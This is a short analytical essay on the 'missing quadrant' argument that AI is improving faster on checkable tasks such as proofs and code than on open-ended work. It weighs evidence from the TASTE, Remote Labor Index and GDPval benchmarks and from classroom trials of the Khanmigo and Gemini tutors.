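Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how people and organisations change than on what the systems can do.

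AI systems have proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians for more than a century, yet the best model in *TASTE* agreed with researchers about which of two research proposals was better only 60% of the time. The gap is smaller in programming, where models that can write correct code still fail to satisfy maintainers on many problems. One would expect this pattern if checkable rewards are the most effective part of training, because developers can use them for proofs and tests but not for judgement or style.

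It is less certain whether the gap is growing. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months, and much of that work, such as animation and design, has no answer that a computer can check. GDPval's scores also rose quickly. Progress in mathematics may have been faster still, but a count of solved problems and a share of acceptable projects have no common scale, so we can't tell from the two rates whether the gap has widened.

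Part of the apparent gap may also come from tests of open-ended work, such as *TASTE*, that count any disagreement with people as a mistake. But this can't explain the results on the Remote Labor Index, where evaluators could prefer the agent's work but judged the professional's better in most projects.

The tutor trials fit the other part of the three researchers' argument. Khanmigo was available in every session, but most students seldom asked it for help. Gemini came with lesson plans, trained teachers and time set aside for its use. A more capable model might have given the Tennessee students better answers, but they would still have had to ask it for help.
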